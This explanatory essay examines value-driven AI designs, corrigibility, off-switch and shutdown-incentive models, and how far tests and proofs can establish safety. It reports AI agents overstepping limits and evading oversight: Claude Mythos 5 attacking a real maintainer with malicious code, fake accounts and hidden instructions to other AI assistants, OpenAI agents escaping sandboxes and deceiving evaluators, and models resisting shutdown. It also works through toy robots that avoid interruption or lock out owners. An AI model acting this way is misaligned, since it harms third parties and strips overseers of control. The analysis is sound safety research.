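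The researchers split the players into three groups. The first group saw only the proposed routes. The second also got a brief reason, for example that a route was in the top 1 percent for saving time. The third got a full explanation, which included how the route would set back the other goals and how the scouts' estimate of the weights had changed.

The researchers compared how the scouts and the player ranked the four goals. A score of 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order, and 0 no relation. At the end of the game, the scores were about 0.2 without explanations, 0.4 with brief ones and 0.5 with full ones. Ignoring ties, 0.5 means the scouts had about three-quarters of the six pairs of goals in the right order, and 0.2 means about 60 percent, where guessing would get half. The groups with explanations were already ahead a quarter of the way through. The difference between brief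 and full explanations was not statistically significant here.

Full explanations did help players understand the scouts. In the second half of the game, players who had them estimated the scouts' current weights better than the other groups did. Players without explanations were no better at this at the end than at the beginning, even after watching the scouts for about 15 rounds. This is good evidence that people understand a machine's priorities better when it displays them than when they can only watch its behavior.

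Trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this may be because the scouts always reached their destination and were unlikely to make a catastrophic mistake.

The results come from 135 students, 45 in each group. The researchers excluded another 19 who failed an attention check and 13 who were statistical outliers. Removing the outliers may make the results look a little tidier than they were. The researchers also left for future work the question of whether scouts with a better estimate of the player's values perform better.

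### What a fixed list leaves out

Yuan and colleagues coded the human needs into their game beforehand and left only the weights for the scouts to learn. Yet they say they are imitating a realistic situation, in which human needs are too diverse to code into a robot in advance.

Suppose a player rejects a route to some gold because it crosses a field where children are playing. The scouts have no goal that concerns children, and their four weights must add up to 100 percent, so they must attribute the rejection to one of those four goals. They will probably conclude that gold matters less than they thought, and in the next round one of them may cross the same field to look at a bomb. A full explanation ("gold is now less important") would let the player see the mistake. But even with the scouts' values fully readable, the player can't correct them, because the only possible replies are "accept"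 and "reject", and neither can add a goal about children.

In China, Science and Technology Daily's *Fostering Robots' Value Alignment with Humans* (2022) described this work as inserting a "heart" into machines so that they can "read" human values. This overstates what the program does, which is estimate four percentages.

The scouts' values are also only partly built in. The designers supplied the list of values, and the scouts learned the weights from people's approval, which resembles how developers train large models. BIGAI's later work goes further in this direction. *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) starts with robots equipped with large language models and aims to have them learn people's preferences about household jobs and apply them in new situations.

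### Knowing that an attack is wrong

To give a large model values, developers typically write down how it should behave, train it on examples, and then reward the answers that people, or other models applying the written principles, rate highly. Zeng and colleagues compare such rewards to parents shouting "no" and "yes" as they follow a child who has a PhD but no sense of right and wrong. Hannas and colleagues see no guarantee that the lessons carry over to new questions. They cite a study in which the same model made widely different ethical decisions when given the same dilemma in different languages.

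An incident in July 2026 is stronger evidence because it concerns what a model did, not only what it answered. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how good models are at cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran such tests with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. One of the models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model went beyond the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations.

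In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation for AISI in a simulation. On a long task, a model works from a summary of its work so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They either asked the model about the attack or let it continue its task.

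With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. After they added a section to the summary with an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would cause harm. For three of the six, this gap between answers and actions was no longer clear when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

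So large models can state a value without acting on it, as Zhu's argument supposes. How often this happens varies a great deal. Järviniemi and colleagues also put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and counted how often each one tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason for holding back in other runs |
|---|---|---|
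| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's models attacked much less after Mythos 5, while OpenAI's attacked more with each version. The newer Anthropic models' low figures are hard to interpret because these models also noticed far more often that someone might be testing their alignment, and models that notice this generally don't attack. GPT-6 Astra's high figure is also uncertain. In 89 percent of its runs, it wrote that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it might behave differently on a real network.

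It's less clear that an explicit value function would have prevented the attack, because much of what went wrong concerned the model's beliefs about the world. Mythos 5 often wrote that the maintainer was a simulated character, and gave bad reasons. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would also have one. All the invalid reasons the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. They call this "motivated reasoning".

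Suppose an explicit agent gets 10 points for finishing its task and loses 100 for harming a real person. If *p* is its estimate of the probability that the maintainer is real, attacking the maintainer to finish the task has an expected score of 10 − 100*p*. The agent holds back at *p* = 0.9, where the score is −80, but attacks at *p* = 0.05, where the score is 5, even though its values are the same. An overseer could look up *p*, which is an advantage over a large model, but would still have to notice that it was wrong. BIGAI also wants an agent's values to drive its reason. If this means that goals influence the agent's beliefs as well as its actions, the design would make this kind of error more likely.

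### Ten hours a week

Now suppose that an agent's beliefs are accurate and that its value function governs everything it does. The function can still leave something out. A household robot has 10 hours of battery a week to divide between laundry (*a* hours), cooking (*b*) and the garden (*c*). The owner values all three, and the first hour on each job helps more than the fifth, so the true value of a week is

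√*a* + √*b* + √*c*.

The designer lives in an apartment and forgets the garden. The robot's value function is √*a* + √*b*, which is a proxy for what the owner wants. This is what happens as the robot moves hours out of the garden and splits them between the other two jobs:

| Hours in the garden | Robot's score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3.33 | 3.65 | 5.48 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 5.41 |
| 1 | 4.24 | 5.24 |
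| 0.1 | 4.45 | 4.77 |
| 0 | 4.47 | 4.47 |

The robot's score rises from 3.65 to 4.47 while the true value to the owner falls from 5.48 to 4.47. Most of this loss comes late. Moving the first 1.33 hours out of the garden lowers the true value by only 0.06, but moving the last six minutes lowers it by 0.29 and raises the robot's score by 0.02. A weaker optimizer would have stopped earlier and done less harm, so this kind of fault gets worse as the agent gets better at maximizing its score.

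A trial run might not reveal the problem. If the robot starts with 8 hours in the garden and one hour each on laundry and cooking, the true value is 4.83. As it moves hours from the garden to the other two jobs, both its own score and the true value rise until the three jobs get equal time. A tester who stopped there would conclude that the value function was working well.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell model an agent whose goal mentions only some of the features of the world that a person cares about. They prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that optimizes such a goal indefinitely will make the person's overall utility arbitrarily low. Roughly, the features must compete for limited resources, the person must always want more of each, and the neglected features must be able to fall far enough that their loss outweighs any gain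 in the rest.

The garden doesn't meet the last condition, since √*c* can't fall below zero and the worst possible loss is about 1 point. If the true value were ln *a* + ln *b* + ln *c*, it would fall without limit as *c* approached zero. The square-root formula is probably closer to how we value a garden, and the logarithmic one to how we value breathable air. The theorem also doesn't cover an agent that stops at "good enough", or goals that don't compete for the same resources.

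The result applies to large models too, because the ratings that developers use as rewards are also a proxy, but the two kinds of design are likely to fail in different ways. A written value function reliably drives the agent, but it covers only what somebody thought to write down. A large model has learned from its training text that people care about gardens and thousands of other things that no designer would list, but it may not act on this knowledge. Readability helps less with omissions than with other faults. Someone who reads √*a* + √*b* can check that both terms are correct, but won't notice that the garden is missing unless they happen to think of it.

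Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the person can do better by updating the agent's goal over time. The scouts updated their weights from round to round, but the owner would need to be able to add a term to their goal to save the garden.

### A rule that took credit

A value function can also fail when the agent can alter the score. This happened in the early 1980s in Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. Eurisko used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to look for new concepts in mathematics and other fields, and it could write new heuristics. Each heuristic had a numerical worth, which rose when the heuristic contributed to a valuable discovery.

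One of the rules that Eurisko wrote soon had almost the highest possible worth. Lenat couldn't see why until he watched it run and found that whenever another rule made a valuable discovery, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers. The scoring system was meant to reward useful rules, but it rewarded any rule whose name was on the list.

This case supports readable designs. The rule was a short, named piece of code, and the trick was obvious once Lenat examined it. If a neural network learned the same trick, it might be spread over millions of weights. The rule was also easier to notice because the suspicious number was so high. A rule that credited itself with one discovery in twenty might have gone unnoticed for much longer, particularly in a program with as many rules as XCON.

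Lenat's repair counts against the idea that good values make guardrails unnecessary. Eurisko's rules could change almost any part of the program, so they could have changed any safeguard he wrote as another rule. He eventually put a small part of the code where the rules couldn't modify it.

### Whose values

Somebody also has to decide what goes into a value function. Zhu says that trust between people rests on "value identity", but he doesn't say whose values a machine should share. Hannas and colleagues first write that his AI would have a value system matching that of its users, then guess that it would run on the Party's values and reinforce state ideology, "potentially forever". These two accounts agree only if the users share the Party's values. The Tong Test, Zhu's scheme for grading general AI, distinguishes an agent's own values from those of society and of the group, but it doesn't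 specify which society's values count.

In the scouting game, the researchers assigned each player's values as a set of percentages, and the scouts learned these values from the player's replies. The scouts would have learned a player's own wishes in the same way, so a robot that learns values from its commander learns whatever the commander is acting on, including orders.

This also applies to large models, whose developers decide which principles to write down, whose ratings to use and which complaints to act on. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish long documents about how their models should behave, and few of the people who use the models had any say in them. China's 2023 rules require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values".

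An explicit value function would make the choice of values easier to inspect. If "loyalty to the state" had a weight of 40 percent, anyone with access to the formula could see it, although the builders might not give users that access. The same readability would make the values easier to dictate. A government that wants a large model to hold a certain view has to rely on training that may not carry over to new questions, but with a written value function it could change the number.

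## Whether an agent that sets its own goals accepts correction

People can change a number in an agent's value function only if the agent lets them. The household robot whose designer forgot the garden spends no time there and scores 4.47 points a week. If the owner adds the garden to its formula, the robot will divide its hours evenly among three jobs, and such a week is worth only 3.65 points under its current formula. A robot that compares futures by its current formula would therefore lose 0.82 points a week by accepting the correction. If it can only fold and cook, it has to accept anyway, but if it can also change the password to its own settings, it gains 0.82 points a week by locking the owner out.

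### Initiative and obedience

Zhu Songchun wants agents that find their own tasks and decide by their own values. In his interview with Yuan, he describes finding tasks as 眼里有活儿, roughly "seeing what needs to be done", a phrase Chinese speakers use for good workers. He also wants people to be able to control these agents, so someone must be able to tell an agent that a task it has found doesn't need doing.

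Zhang Bo has acknowledged the conflict. The newsletter essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* quotes him, in English translation, as saying that if machines are to become intelligent, "we cannot make them completely obey human 'control'", and that they need some freedom and initiative. This reading depends heavily on the translation. Cui (2022) reports in *Experts*, a *China Daily* article on a speech Zhang gave in Wuzhen, that he asked for "liberty and autonomy" for the AI industry, which is a much milder request. If both versions come from the same remark, one of them is wrong about whether he meant machines or the industry.

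As the essay translates it, the remark seems to conflict with third-generation AI, which Zhang and colleagues present as a way to safe, trustworthy and reliable systems. The two are compatible if "control" means dictating every act. An agent can choose its own tasks and still accept correction, just as a good housekeeper decides alone to wash the curtains but stops when the owner objects. It's less clear that a machine built to pick whatever scores highest will stop when told to.

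### Why a planner avoids interruption

Suppose the robot has given itself the task of washing the curtains, which will earn it 10 points. It estimates a 20 percent chance that the owner will hear the washing machine and tell the robot to stop, so starting at once has an expected score of 0.8 × 10 = 8. If it shuts the laundry-room door first, it loses half a point for the time taken, but the chance of an interruption falls to 5 percent. The expected score is then 0.95 × 10 − 0.5 = 9, so the robot shuts the door.

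This robot scores a future state, has a model in which an interruption prevents that state, and searches for the best plan. It can therefore resist interruption even though nobody gave it a wish to survive or a dislike of orders. AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents with goals tend to avoid shutdown and gather resources. Most tasks go better for an agent that is still running and has electricity, money or computing power to use.

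The argument depends on whether an agent has lasting goals and plans ahead, not on whether it is symbolic, because the arithmetic is the same whether the 10 points come from a line of code or from a neural network. XCON was purely symbolic and never tried to stop anyone from switching it off, because it had no model of the people who could. An agent built to Zhu's plan would have an explicit score, a causal model that includes people, and a planner, so the argument fits it more closely than it fits a network that only predicts text.

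Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the argument a mathematical form in 2021, in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. A toy example shows how counting goals can lead to a similar conclusion. A robot can end the day in one of four states: switched off, or with the laundry, the cooking or the gardening done. If it switches itself off now, only the "off" state is possible, while staying on leaves the other three open. A goal gives each state a different score. Four scores can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways, and "off" gets the highest score in only 6 of them. In the other 18, staying on is best. With 99 states besides "off", staying on would be best for 99 percent of goals.

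The count assumes that the agent plans perfectly and knows where each action leads. It also assumes that all arrangements of the scores are equally likely, and that being off is a single state while being on lets the agent reach many states.

Such a result is a weak forecast, because nobody chooses a robot's goal by shuffling scores. A designer can give the top score to being off when the owner asks, and training favors some goals over others. Real agents also plan imperfectly, and one that looks only ten minutes ahead has nothing to gain from preventing tomorrow's shutdown. Even an agent that prefers to stay on may not resist, since resisting could leave it worse off. But the curtain example doesn't depend on random goals, only on a designer who wrote a formula about housework and didn't think about interruptions.

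### A game with an off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) looks for conditions under which a robot would have an incentive to let people stop it. The robot moves first. It can act, switch itself off, or defer by letting a person decide whether to switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) sets out a version in which the robot tries to maximize the person's utility. In this version, the person knows what the action is worth, but the robot knows only how likely each possible value is.

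Suppose a robot finds a box of old clothes in the attic and gives itself the task of taking it to a charity shop. With probability 0.6, the owner would be glad to be rid of the box, and the trip is worth +10. With probability 0.4, the box contains a wedding dress the owner wants to keep, and the trip is worth −20.

- Acting: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2
- Switching off: 0
- Deferring: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

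An informed owner allows the good trip and stops the bad one, so the robot does best by asking. The off switch is worth 6 points to the robot in this case, so the robot would have a reason to repair the switch if it broke.

A robot that is certain the trip is worth +10 expects 10 points whether it acts or defers to an owner who never errs, so it gains nothing by asking. If the owner sometimes errs, it prefers not to ask. This is how the choice changes when the owner gives the wrong answer one time in ten:

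| Robot's probability that the trip is good | Acting | Deferring | Best choice for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 4.6 | Defer |
| 0.9 | 7 | 7.9 | Defer |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 8.45 | Act |
| 1 | 10 | 9 | Act |

The robot stops asking when it is about 95 percent sure, whether or not that confidence is justified, so an overconfident robot will carry the wedding dress out of the house. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves a more general result. The robot never disables its off switch if the person is fully rational, but if the person's rationality has limits, the robot leaves the switch working only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

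Uncertainty may not be enough either. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists other cases where the result fails, such as when the robot starts with wrong beliefs about how rational the person is or what they value. The robot may also be able to get the same information another way. If it can find out about the dress by reading the owner's messages, it expects 6 points from reading and then deciding, compared with 4.6 from asking an owner who errs one time in ten. So it may prefer to disable the switch, read the messages, and decide for itself.

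An agent with a fixed value function can still be unsure about facts, so a robot clearing an attic will ask what is in a box. Once it knows, the owner's wishes affect its decision only to the extent that its value function includes them. Suppose the box holds old coats that the owner wants to keep because they belonged to a grandmother. A robot that is uncertain about the owner's values learns from this that removing the box is worth less than it thought. If the robot instead assigns a fixed 10 points to a cleared attic, it treats the owner's order to leave the box only as a loss of those 10 points.

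A knowledge-driven design could include the missing uncertainty by replacing the single number for a cleared attic with a range of possible numbers and their probabilities. This would be easier to do in an explicit formula than in a neural network. But the value function would then represent the agent's estimate of what somebody else wants, whereas Zhu describes agents that act on their own values.

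### Why a shutdown term is hard to write

An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction or shutdown even when doing so conflicts with its current goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates conditions that Nate Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, and it tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break. The philosopher Elliott Thornley uses a narrower definition, in which the agent shuts down when someone presses the button and doesn't try to prevent or cause the press.

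A designer can add a penalty for ignoring correction to a written value function, but the agent may then gain by preventing the correction. Suppose the laundry robot expects 10 more points from today's work, and the designer subtracts 100 points if it carries on after the owner presses the stop button. The robot will now stop when the button is pressed, but it earns the remaining 10 points only if the owner doesn't press it. The robot therefore gains by keeping the owner from pressing the button, for instance by hiding a scorched shirt.

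The designer then adds a reward of 15 points for stopping on request. This is more than the work would earn, so the robot gains by scorching a shirt in front of the owner to get the button pressed. The reward has to equal what the remaining work would earn, so it must start at exactly 10 points and the program must lower it as the work gets done. The robot then gains nothing by preventing or causing a press. But it also has no reason to spend a minute repairing a broken button, or to program a helper robot to obey a stop button.

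In 2010, Stuart Armstrong proposed balancing the scores in roughly this way and called the method "utility indifference". *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) argues that the method removes some incentives around shutdown but doesn't ensure that the agent is honest or that the agents it builds will inherit the balanced scores. A designer could instead penalize the robot for preventing a press, but would have to define what counts as preventing one. For example, shutting the laundry-room door keeps the noise down for the neighbors, but it also keeps the owner from hearing the machine.

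Researchers don't fully agree on how an agent should treat its own shutdown. *Core Safety Values* requires that an agent never seek it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* drops that condition, because an agent whose actions are about to cause a catastrophe perhaps should encourage people to stop it. It also makes the right response to a shutdown command depend on the circumstances, since a robot carrying a pan of boiling oil probably shouldn't let go the moment a child shouts "off".

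Thornley's own proposal changes which plans an agent compares. As *The Veto Variable* describes it, the agent has incomplete preferences and is neutral between futures of different lengths. The robot would prefer four folded shirts to three if both plans end at noon, but it would have no preference between three shirts by noon and eight by evening. It would then have no reason to give anything up for a longer day, even if it were certain about its goals. Such preferences would be difficult to combine with a single value function, because a function that gives every plan a number also ranks every pair of plans. *The Veto Variable*, from September 2026, still counts designing an agent that is stably indifferent to correction as an unsolved problem.

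### Learning values from people

Zhu's group can answer that its agents don't have to keep their values fixed. The scouts in its computer game updated their values after each reply from the player. An agent that does this can learn from an objection, which is an improvement on an agent with fixed values.

But the scouts treated "no" as information rather than an order, since they then set off on a new route without asking again. That may be fine in a game. A household robot that worked the same way would hear "don't wash the curtains", conclude that the owner wants to save water, and start cleaning the carpets with dry foam, so the owner would have informed the robot without stopping it.

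Learning also makes an agent less uncertain. The robot in the attic stops asking once it is about 95 percent certain, and each reply can bring it closer to that point. This does little harm if it has learned the right values by then. But if its list of possible values leaves out the garden, it may become almost certain of the wrong ones and stop listening to the person who could correct it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* leaves open whether designers can choose starting beliefs that favor deferring to people.

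### Reading the plan before it runs

Explicit designs have a clearer advantage when people inspect an agent's goals before it acts. Someone who opened the planner in the curtain example would find two plans with scores of 8 and 9, and could see that the better score came from a lower chance of interruption. The overseer would then have good evidence of evasion before the robot touched the door. With a large model, an overseer would have to rely on the model's written reasoning, which may not mention interruption, or on tools that trace what happens inside the network.

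The advantage shrinks as the agent becomes more general. A robot that gives itself 300 small tasks a day and weighs 100 plans for each produces 30,000 plans a day, so the overseer would need a program to pick out the suspicious ones. That program would have to tell whether a plan shuts a door for the neighbors' sake or to keep the owner out. If a neural network scored the plans without scoring interruptions separately, the overseer might see only that plans with a shut door score higher.

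Inspection also requires a way to block a plan. If the planner accounts for an inspector that blocks some plans, plans that pass inspection will score higher, and a good planner will find plans that look harmless, only some of which are. To guard against the others, the blocking mechanism has to be somewhere the agent can't change it, like the code that Lenat protected in Eurisko. Zhu's "cage" for new agents serves the same purpose.

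### Obedience at the top of the list

Designers could also rank obedience above everything else. This is called a lexicographic ranking because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that AI systems need such a ranking so that shutdown commands take strict priority over all other tasks. "Non-Archimedean" means that no amount of a lower good can outweigh a higher one.

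*Core Safety Values* proposes five separate scores. In order of priority, they reward deferring to people, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, having little impact on the surroundings and doing the task. The task score has an upper limit, and the weights are so far apart that a lower-priority score can't outweigh a higher-priority one. This deals with several of the faults in the simple shutdown term. For example, a robot that hid the scorched shirt would lose more points for untruthfulness than it could gain by folding.

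The ranking would be easy to write into a knowledge-driven design, and people could read it there. But the robot's behavior still depends on how it recognizes a command. Suppose obedience is worth 1,000 points and the task at most 10. Over the noise of the washing machine, the robot hears "stop" and estimates a 0.5 percent chance that the owner, not the television, said it. Ignoring the word loses 0.005 × 1,000 = 5 points on average, and finishing the wash gains 10, so the robot carries on. This is sensible if the estimate is good, but if the owner did say "stop", the robot has disobeyed while following its ranking exactly.

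A truly strict ranking has the opposite fault, because even a one-in-a-million chance of missing an order would matter more than all the laundry. The robot might keep checking its microphone instead of doing the laundry. *Core Safety Values* acknowledges that the main remaining problem is learning accurate stand-ins for the five scores. Its proofs move the risk from hidden incentives to the quality of the training data and the tests.

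If obedience ranked above the agent's other values, those values would decide only when nobody objected, so Zhu would also have to accept an agent that is less "value-driven" than the one he describes. That seems a minor drawback for a household robot. But because a robot that obeys anyone would also obey a burglar, it becomes more important to settle whose orders count.

### A machine that is moral from within

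Zeng Yi hopes for an AI that would behave well without anyone ranking its goals. Zeng's undated slides, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, outline a path from value alignment, which Zeng labels passive, to an active "moral AI". A machine would first learn to perceive itself and distinguish itself from others, then to understand what others think, share what they feel, and act for their benefit. Moral intuition, reasoning and decisions would come last. Zeng takes inspiration from Wang Yangming, a Ming dynasty philosopher who taught that people have innate moral knowledge and that knowledge and action are one.

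This addresses a real weakness of large models, which is that what they say can differ from what they do, as it did when Claude Mythos 5 described its attack. In the kind of machine Zeng wants, knowing that an attack would harm someone would be enough to prevent the attack.

The experiments he cites mostly concern the first steps of the path. His group has built a model that reproduces the rubber hand illusion, in which people come to feel that an artificial hand is their own. It has also built a robot that recognizes itself in a mirror, a model of robot pain, and what the slides call "very initial" altruistic behavior. None of these steps guarantees the next. Understanding what other people think can help a machine deceive them as well as care for them. A machine that shares someone's distress has a reason to help, but it could also relieve its own distress by leaving the room.

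Successfully giving the machine compassion might not make it correctable either. A loving daughter may take her father's car keys over his objections, and she may be right. A robot that is sure it is acting out of compassion has nothing to gain from asking, just like the robot that is certain about the box. A sense of self could also make correction harder. If a pain model marks damage to the robot's body as bad, its designers have to make sure that being switched off doesn't count as damage.

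Zeng relies on human control as well as machine morality. In the slides, he lists "meaningful and sufficient human control" as something people must not give up, and warns that an AI that evolves by itself might change its goal. At the World Peace Forum in Beijing in July 2026, he said that people must never forget their responsibility to control AI, according to the news site Guancha.

### Large models and the order to stop

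Large models also pursue the goals people give them by unwanted means. In September 2026, the state broadcaster CCTV reported on a July incident that a United Nations scientific panel had just covered in a brief. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity exercise in which its agents were supposed to stay in isolated environments. Without orders from any person, the agents broke out, communicated with one another, deceived the evaluators, tried to cover up their cheating, and entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

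Zeng told CCTV that the agents had no intention of hurting anyone. In his view, they had learned unacceptable methods that are common in internet data, and people hadn't calibrated the agents' values well enough to rule those methods out. His explanation is close to Omohundro's argument, in which an agent can cause harm without ill will, simply by pursuing a goal. It also suggests that the remedy is better training in values, which doesn't require a different architecture.

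The ability to stop an agent is of little use to people who don't know it is doing something wrong. CCTV also reports that in June an OpenAI agent accessed files on an Australian government health insurance portal without permission, including some that weren't public. According to Australia's prime minister, OpenAI didn't notify the country until 10 September.

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish also tested shutdown directly and reported the result in *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026). The link to incomplete tasks fits the planning argument, because shutdown would keep a model from finishing its work. Only some models resisted, so resistance isn't an unavoidable property of large models. *ShutdownMod* (2026) presents a way to turn any record of an agent's actions into a shutdown test, so that researchers don't have to invent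 a new situation each time.

Developers of large models can train for obedience, though they can't write it into a formula. *The Veto Variable* describes a proposal by the researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks rewarding deference and penalizing attempts to avoid shutdown could plausibly make corrigibility stable. Instructions also help, though Mythos 5 sometimes attacked even when told not to.

A shutdown test would also suit Tong Tong. Testers could wait until she had given herself a task, tell her halfway through to stop, and count how often she stopped. Since her values are supposed to be explicit, they could then gradually raise the value she places on finishing and see whether she ever carried on despite the instruction.

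## What tests and proofs have shown

Zhu Songchun's group has designed an examination for general AI. In *The Tong Test*, Peng, Han and colleagues (2024), with Zhu as last author, propose to grade agents by what they do in a simulated world of furniture, physics and other people, some of them real people who join through virtual reality. They argue that no fixed list of tasks can show that an agent is general, because if 100 tasks are too few, so are 101. Their simulator therefore has to keep generating new tasks. An order to stop halfway through a task the agent chose itself would fit easily into this examination.

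### A cup at the edge of a table

The simulator describes a scene by quantities that can change, such as how full a cup is or where a person believes the cup to be. Each task has a starting scene and a target scene, such as an empty cup and a full one. The simulator makes a new task by choosing different objects, people and quantities.

Tasks draw on five abilities (vision, language, reasoning, motor skills and learning) and on the agent's values. Each of these six dimensions has five levels. For values, the levels run from survival needs through emotional and social values to the values of a group. Clearing a table, for example, might need level 2 in vision and values, and level 3 in motor skills and reasoning. An agent's level in each dimension is that of the hardest task it can complete, so the test gives six numbers.

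To test an agent's values, the examiners put it in a scene and give it no instructions. In one scene, a cup sits dangerously close to the edge of a table. If the agent moves it to a safer place, Peng and colleagues take this as a sign that it values safety. But the agent might simply prefer tidy tables, or earlier training might have rewarded it for moving cups. An examiner could inspect a knowledge-driven agent's value function to see which explanation is right, but the score depends only on behavior.

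Grading an agent by the hardest task it completes makes sense for abilities but works badly for safety, which depends on the agent's worst behavior. A robot that once moved hot coffee away from a child may fail to move the next nine cups. It is also odd to reward survival, the lowest level of value, in a machine that should accept shutdown.

The paper describes no test of deception, resistance to correction or behavior under attack. Its closest example is a household agent that must decide whether to obey a small child who wants sharp scissors. A good agent refuses that request, so a test of resistance to correction would also need a case where the agent should obey, such as the owner telling it to put the scissors down. The simulator could handle such tests. To test for deception, examiners could let the agent scorch a shirt and then check what the owner believes about it, since the simulated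 scenes already include people's beliefs. To test behavior under attack, they could have a stranger walk in and claim to be the owner.

Peng and colleagues combine good values with a guardrail, like Zhu's "cage". They call it essential that systems independent of the agent constrain the tasks it generates and what it does.

The paper is a proposal and reports no scores for Tong Tong or any large model, so this test doesn't establish BIGAI's claim that she has the mental level of a child of five or six. More work of this kind could run on TongSIM, a platform from December 2025 that *TongSIM* (2025) describes as suitable for everything from navigation to simulating a society of agents. Even a full set of scores would need careful interpretation. Mindplex's *The Tong test for AGI* quotes the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel, who considers such tests useful tools to play with but doesn't think they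 can measure general intelligence the way a thermometer measures temperature.

### What a hundred clean runs allow

Suppose the examiners add a stop order, and Tong Tong stops in all 100 trials. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of 100 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which is just under 5 percent for *p* = 0.03. The examiners can therefore rule out only failure rates above about 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A household robot with a 3 percent failure rate that gets one stop order a day would fail to stop about 11 times a year.

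As a rule of thumb, a system that completes *n* trials without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as about 3/*n*. To bring that limit down to one in a million, examiners would need three million trials without a failure.

People easily overestimate what a clean test record proves. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) write that if an autonomous car drives a million miles and the test driver never has to step in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37 percent chance of driving a million miles without a failure. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they get used to them, and then the estimated failure rate no longer applies.

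The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the situations in which people will use the agent. Trials in a hundred simulated living rooms with the same recorded voice are closer to one independent trial than to a hundred. The Tong Test has six dimensions with five levels each, which gives 15,625 combinations of levels, and varying the furniture would add more cases. Peng and colleagues accept that examiners can only try a sample.

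Attackers make the problem worse because they look for situations where the safety measures fail, rather than picking situations at random. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI had outsiders and staff examine ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. An agent may also behave well because it recognizes the test, as the newer Claude models may have done in the simulations by Järviniemi and colleagues. More trials of the same kind don't help with either problem.

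### Checking every state

Researchers can sometimes check an agent more thoroughly than by sampling its behavior if its beliefs, goals and plans are written out as symbols. They use a model checker, a program that starts from the agent's initial state, works out everything that could happen next, and repeats this for each new state until it finds no more. Computer scientists such as Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher have developed model checkers for agents of this kind.

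Take a laundry robot that keeps track of four yes-or-no facts. Three are beliefs: there are clothes to wash, the washing machine is running, and the owner has said stop. The fourth is whether the robot has the goal of washing. It has two rules:

- If you have the goal, there are clothes to wash and the machine is off, start the machine.
- If the owner has said stop and the machine is running, switch the machine off.

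The robot starts with clothes to wash, the goal of washing them, the machine off and no order to stop. Each of these four facts can be true or false, which allows 16 combinations. From the starting state, either the robot starts the machine or the owner says stop, and the checker follows both branches. When a wash finishes, no clothes are left to wash and the robot drops the goal. The checker finds that only 6 of the 16 combinations can occur.

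The designer then asks whether the robot can start the machine after the owner has said stop. The checker finds that it can and prints the shortest sequence of events that leads to this. The owner says stop before the wash begins, but the robot still has its goal, so it starts the machine. The other rule then switches the machine off, and the robot starts it again. Both rules look sensible, and a person reading them one at a time could easily miss the loop.

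If the designer adds "and the owner has not said stop" to the rule that starts the machine, the checker goes through the same six states and finds no way to break the requirement. This proves that the small model always meets the requirement, whereas a hundred trials without a failure could not have ruled out a failure rate of 3 percent.

XCON's maintainers could have used such a tool, since their trouble came from how thousands of rules interacted. But the number of states grows very fast. Each of the three scouts in Zhu's computer game can stand on any of 400 tiles, which gives 400 × 400 × 400 = 64 million arrangements. If each scout is also pursuing one of four goals, there are about 4 billion. If the scouts also remember whether each tile holds a bomb, the total is multiplied by 2⁴⁰⁰, a 121-digit number.

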